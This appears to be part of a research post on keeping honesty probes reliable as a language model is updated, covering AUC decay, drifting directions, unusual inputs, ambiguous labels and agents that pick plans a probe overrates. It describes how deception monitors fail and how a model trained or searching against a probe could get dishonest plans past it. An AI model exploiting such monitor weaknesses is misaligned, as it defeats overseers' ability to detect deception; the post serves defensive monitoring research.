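| Update | Method | Check | AUC if only carried along |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lower-precision weights | Keep the probe | Count false alarms on honest answers | 0.975 |
| 2. More chat training | Keep the probe, reset the threshold | Compare it with a native probe | 0.961 |
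| 3. Fine-tuning for legal work | Keep it if the test allows | Add legal questions to the test | 0.947 |
| 4. Fine-tuning to use new tools | Refit | Compare with the first probe's results | 0.934 |
| 5. New base model of another size | Map the probe, then refit when new labels are ready | Test the mapped probe before using it | 0.921 |
| 6. Training against the probe's score | Refit, and keep a second detector out of training | Check the answers themselves for lies | 0.908 |
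| 7. Long pretraining on new subjects | Refit and track the features behind the score | Read cases where the old and new probes disagree | 0.896 |
| 8. "Honest" splits into "literally true" and "not misleading" | People choose a meaning and relabel | Test both meanings separately | 0.884 |
| 9. Distillation into a smaller model | Keep the probe if the test allows | Test in the real chat format | 0.873 |
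| 10. A model that knows more than its labellers | Refit on questions people can check | Test on facts that people could check only later | 0.861 |

After n updates, the carried probe's AUC is

0.5 + 0.49 × 0.97ⁿ

Since 0.97¹⁰ is 0.737, the tenth value is 0.861. The 97% is assumed, though it lies within the range Alpman and Altun measured for mapped probes on properties of text. Lower precision would probably cause a smaller drop than this.

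If the scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, the probe's detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate falls from 83% to 21%, even though an AUC of 0.86 may still sound useful.

A company that compares each version only with the previous one could easily miss this decline, because no single update lowers AUC by more than 0.015 and the drop would never exceed Duan's limit of 0.05. Measured against the first model's AUC of 0.99, the loss passes 0.05 at the fourth update. If the company refitted then and again at the eighth update, and each refit restored AUC to 0.99, AUC would be 0.96 after ten updates.

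### When losses don't compound this way

Refitting the probe on correct labels removes the earlier losses, because the new probe depends only on what the current model represents and how good the labels are. Mapping directly from the first model to the latest also avoids a chain of maps, though these two models may differ more than consecutive versions do. Some losses happen only once, because if the first map drops the weak directions that a probe was using, later maps can't drop them again.

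Losses can also grow faster than a fixed percentage. Suppose each update turns the honesty direction by 10°, the probe stays frozen and the cosine rule holds. The first update lowers AUC only from 0.990 to 0.989. The result after ten updates depends on where the turns go:

| Ten turns of 10° | Separation kept | AUC after ten updates |
|---|---|---|
| Each into a new direction, at right angles to all earlier ones | 0.985¹⁰ = 86% | 0.977 |
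| All the same way, in one plane | cos 100° = −17% | 0.34 |

In the second case, the probe is at chance after nine updates, and after the tenth it tends to score honest answers as dishonest. Random changes in a space of thousands of dimensions would look more like the first case, while repeated training towards the same goal could look more like the second. A small loss at the first update is therefore weak evidence about the tenth, and the owner should measure the total turn from the first model as well as the turn at each step.

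### Inputs unlike the reference inputs

Even with a careful schedule, four gaps remain. One is that the new model will receive inputs unlike any that the owner used to fit or test the readout. The reference inputs constrain a map only in the directions in which they vary. If u is the part of a new activation that lies outside those directions, and e is the error in the probe's weights there, the score is wrong by e·u. Even perfect accuracy on the reference inputs would not limit that error.

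More varied reference inputs narrow this gap, as they did for Alpman and Altun. The owner can also measure the length of u for each request and send unusual requests to a person. This check won't catch a new situation made of familiar parts, such as a scam that uses only ordinary words.

Byrnes thinks that detecting such edge cases is easier than deciding what to do about them. If nearly every useful plan seems doubtful, an agent that rejects doubtful plans would do very little, and its developers would probably reduce its caution until it became useful again. Asking people for clarification is better, provided they understand the plan. Their answers can then go into the next refit.

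### Accumulated loss

Small losses are hard to detect with an ordinary test set. With 100 honest and 100 dishonest answers, the standard error of an AUC near 0.975 is about 0.01, close to the loss from the first update in the example. To detect the decline, the owner needs a larger test set or has to wait until several losses add up.

Refitting from labelled prompts and keeping a permanent test set for comparison with the first version together narrow this gap most. Compatible training may slow the drift, but in the image experiments its results also worsened over long sequences of updates. Neither method updates the labels. When "honest" splits into separate meanings at the eighth update in the example, tracking features can reveal the split, but people have to choose a meaning and relabel the prompts.

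### Cases people cannot label

Labels that people can check don't separate "this is honest" from "people would judge this honest", the ambiguity behind Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), an earlier post by Byrnes, similarly asks how anyone would know that an activation for "human flourishing" stands for flourishing itself, and not for a person saying the words in a video.

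Byrnes expects a system to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before it learns the intended concept, "don't mislead people." He doubts that the intended concept is simpler, since both require a model of what the other person believes, and "don't get caught" is more closely tied to visible reactions, such as annoyance. If so, stopping training early would make things worse.

Facts that people can check later narrow this gap. Looking for cases where probes that fit all the labels disagree also narrows it, although someone still has to find out which probe is right. Refitting can't supply the missing evidence for facts that nobody will ever check.

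### Plans chosen because they score highest

A test usually measures how well a readout does on typical cases, but an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan selects for exceptional ones, and a plan can score exceptionally high because the readout overrates it.

Suppose one plan in a thousand is dishonest but gets a higher honesty score than any honest plan. A test on 500 random plans has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of including none of these, so the readout might pass with a perfect score. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans will almost certainly pick a dishonest one. The readout has not drifted in this example, so a map or a frozen representation wouldn't help.

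Using the readout as a veto narrows the gap. If 10% of all plans are honest and pass, and 0.1% are dishonest and pass, a random choice among the passing plans is dishonest about 1% of the time. But an agent rarely chooses at random. If dishonest plans serve its other goals better, it will pick them more than 1% of the time.

Labeling the plans that the agent prefers also helps, because random plans seldom expose these errors. The owner can add the labeled plans to the data for the next refit. In the short experiments on training against probes, refitting worked better than keeping the probe frozen. But each refit gives the agent a new score to search against, so the owner still needs an independent detector, and people to check some of the plans that both the probe and the detector approve.
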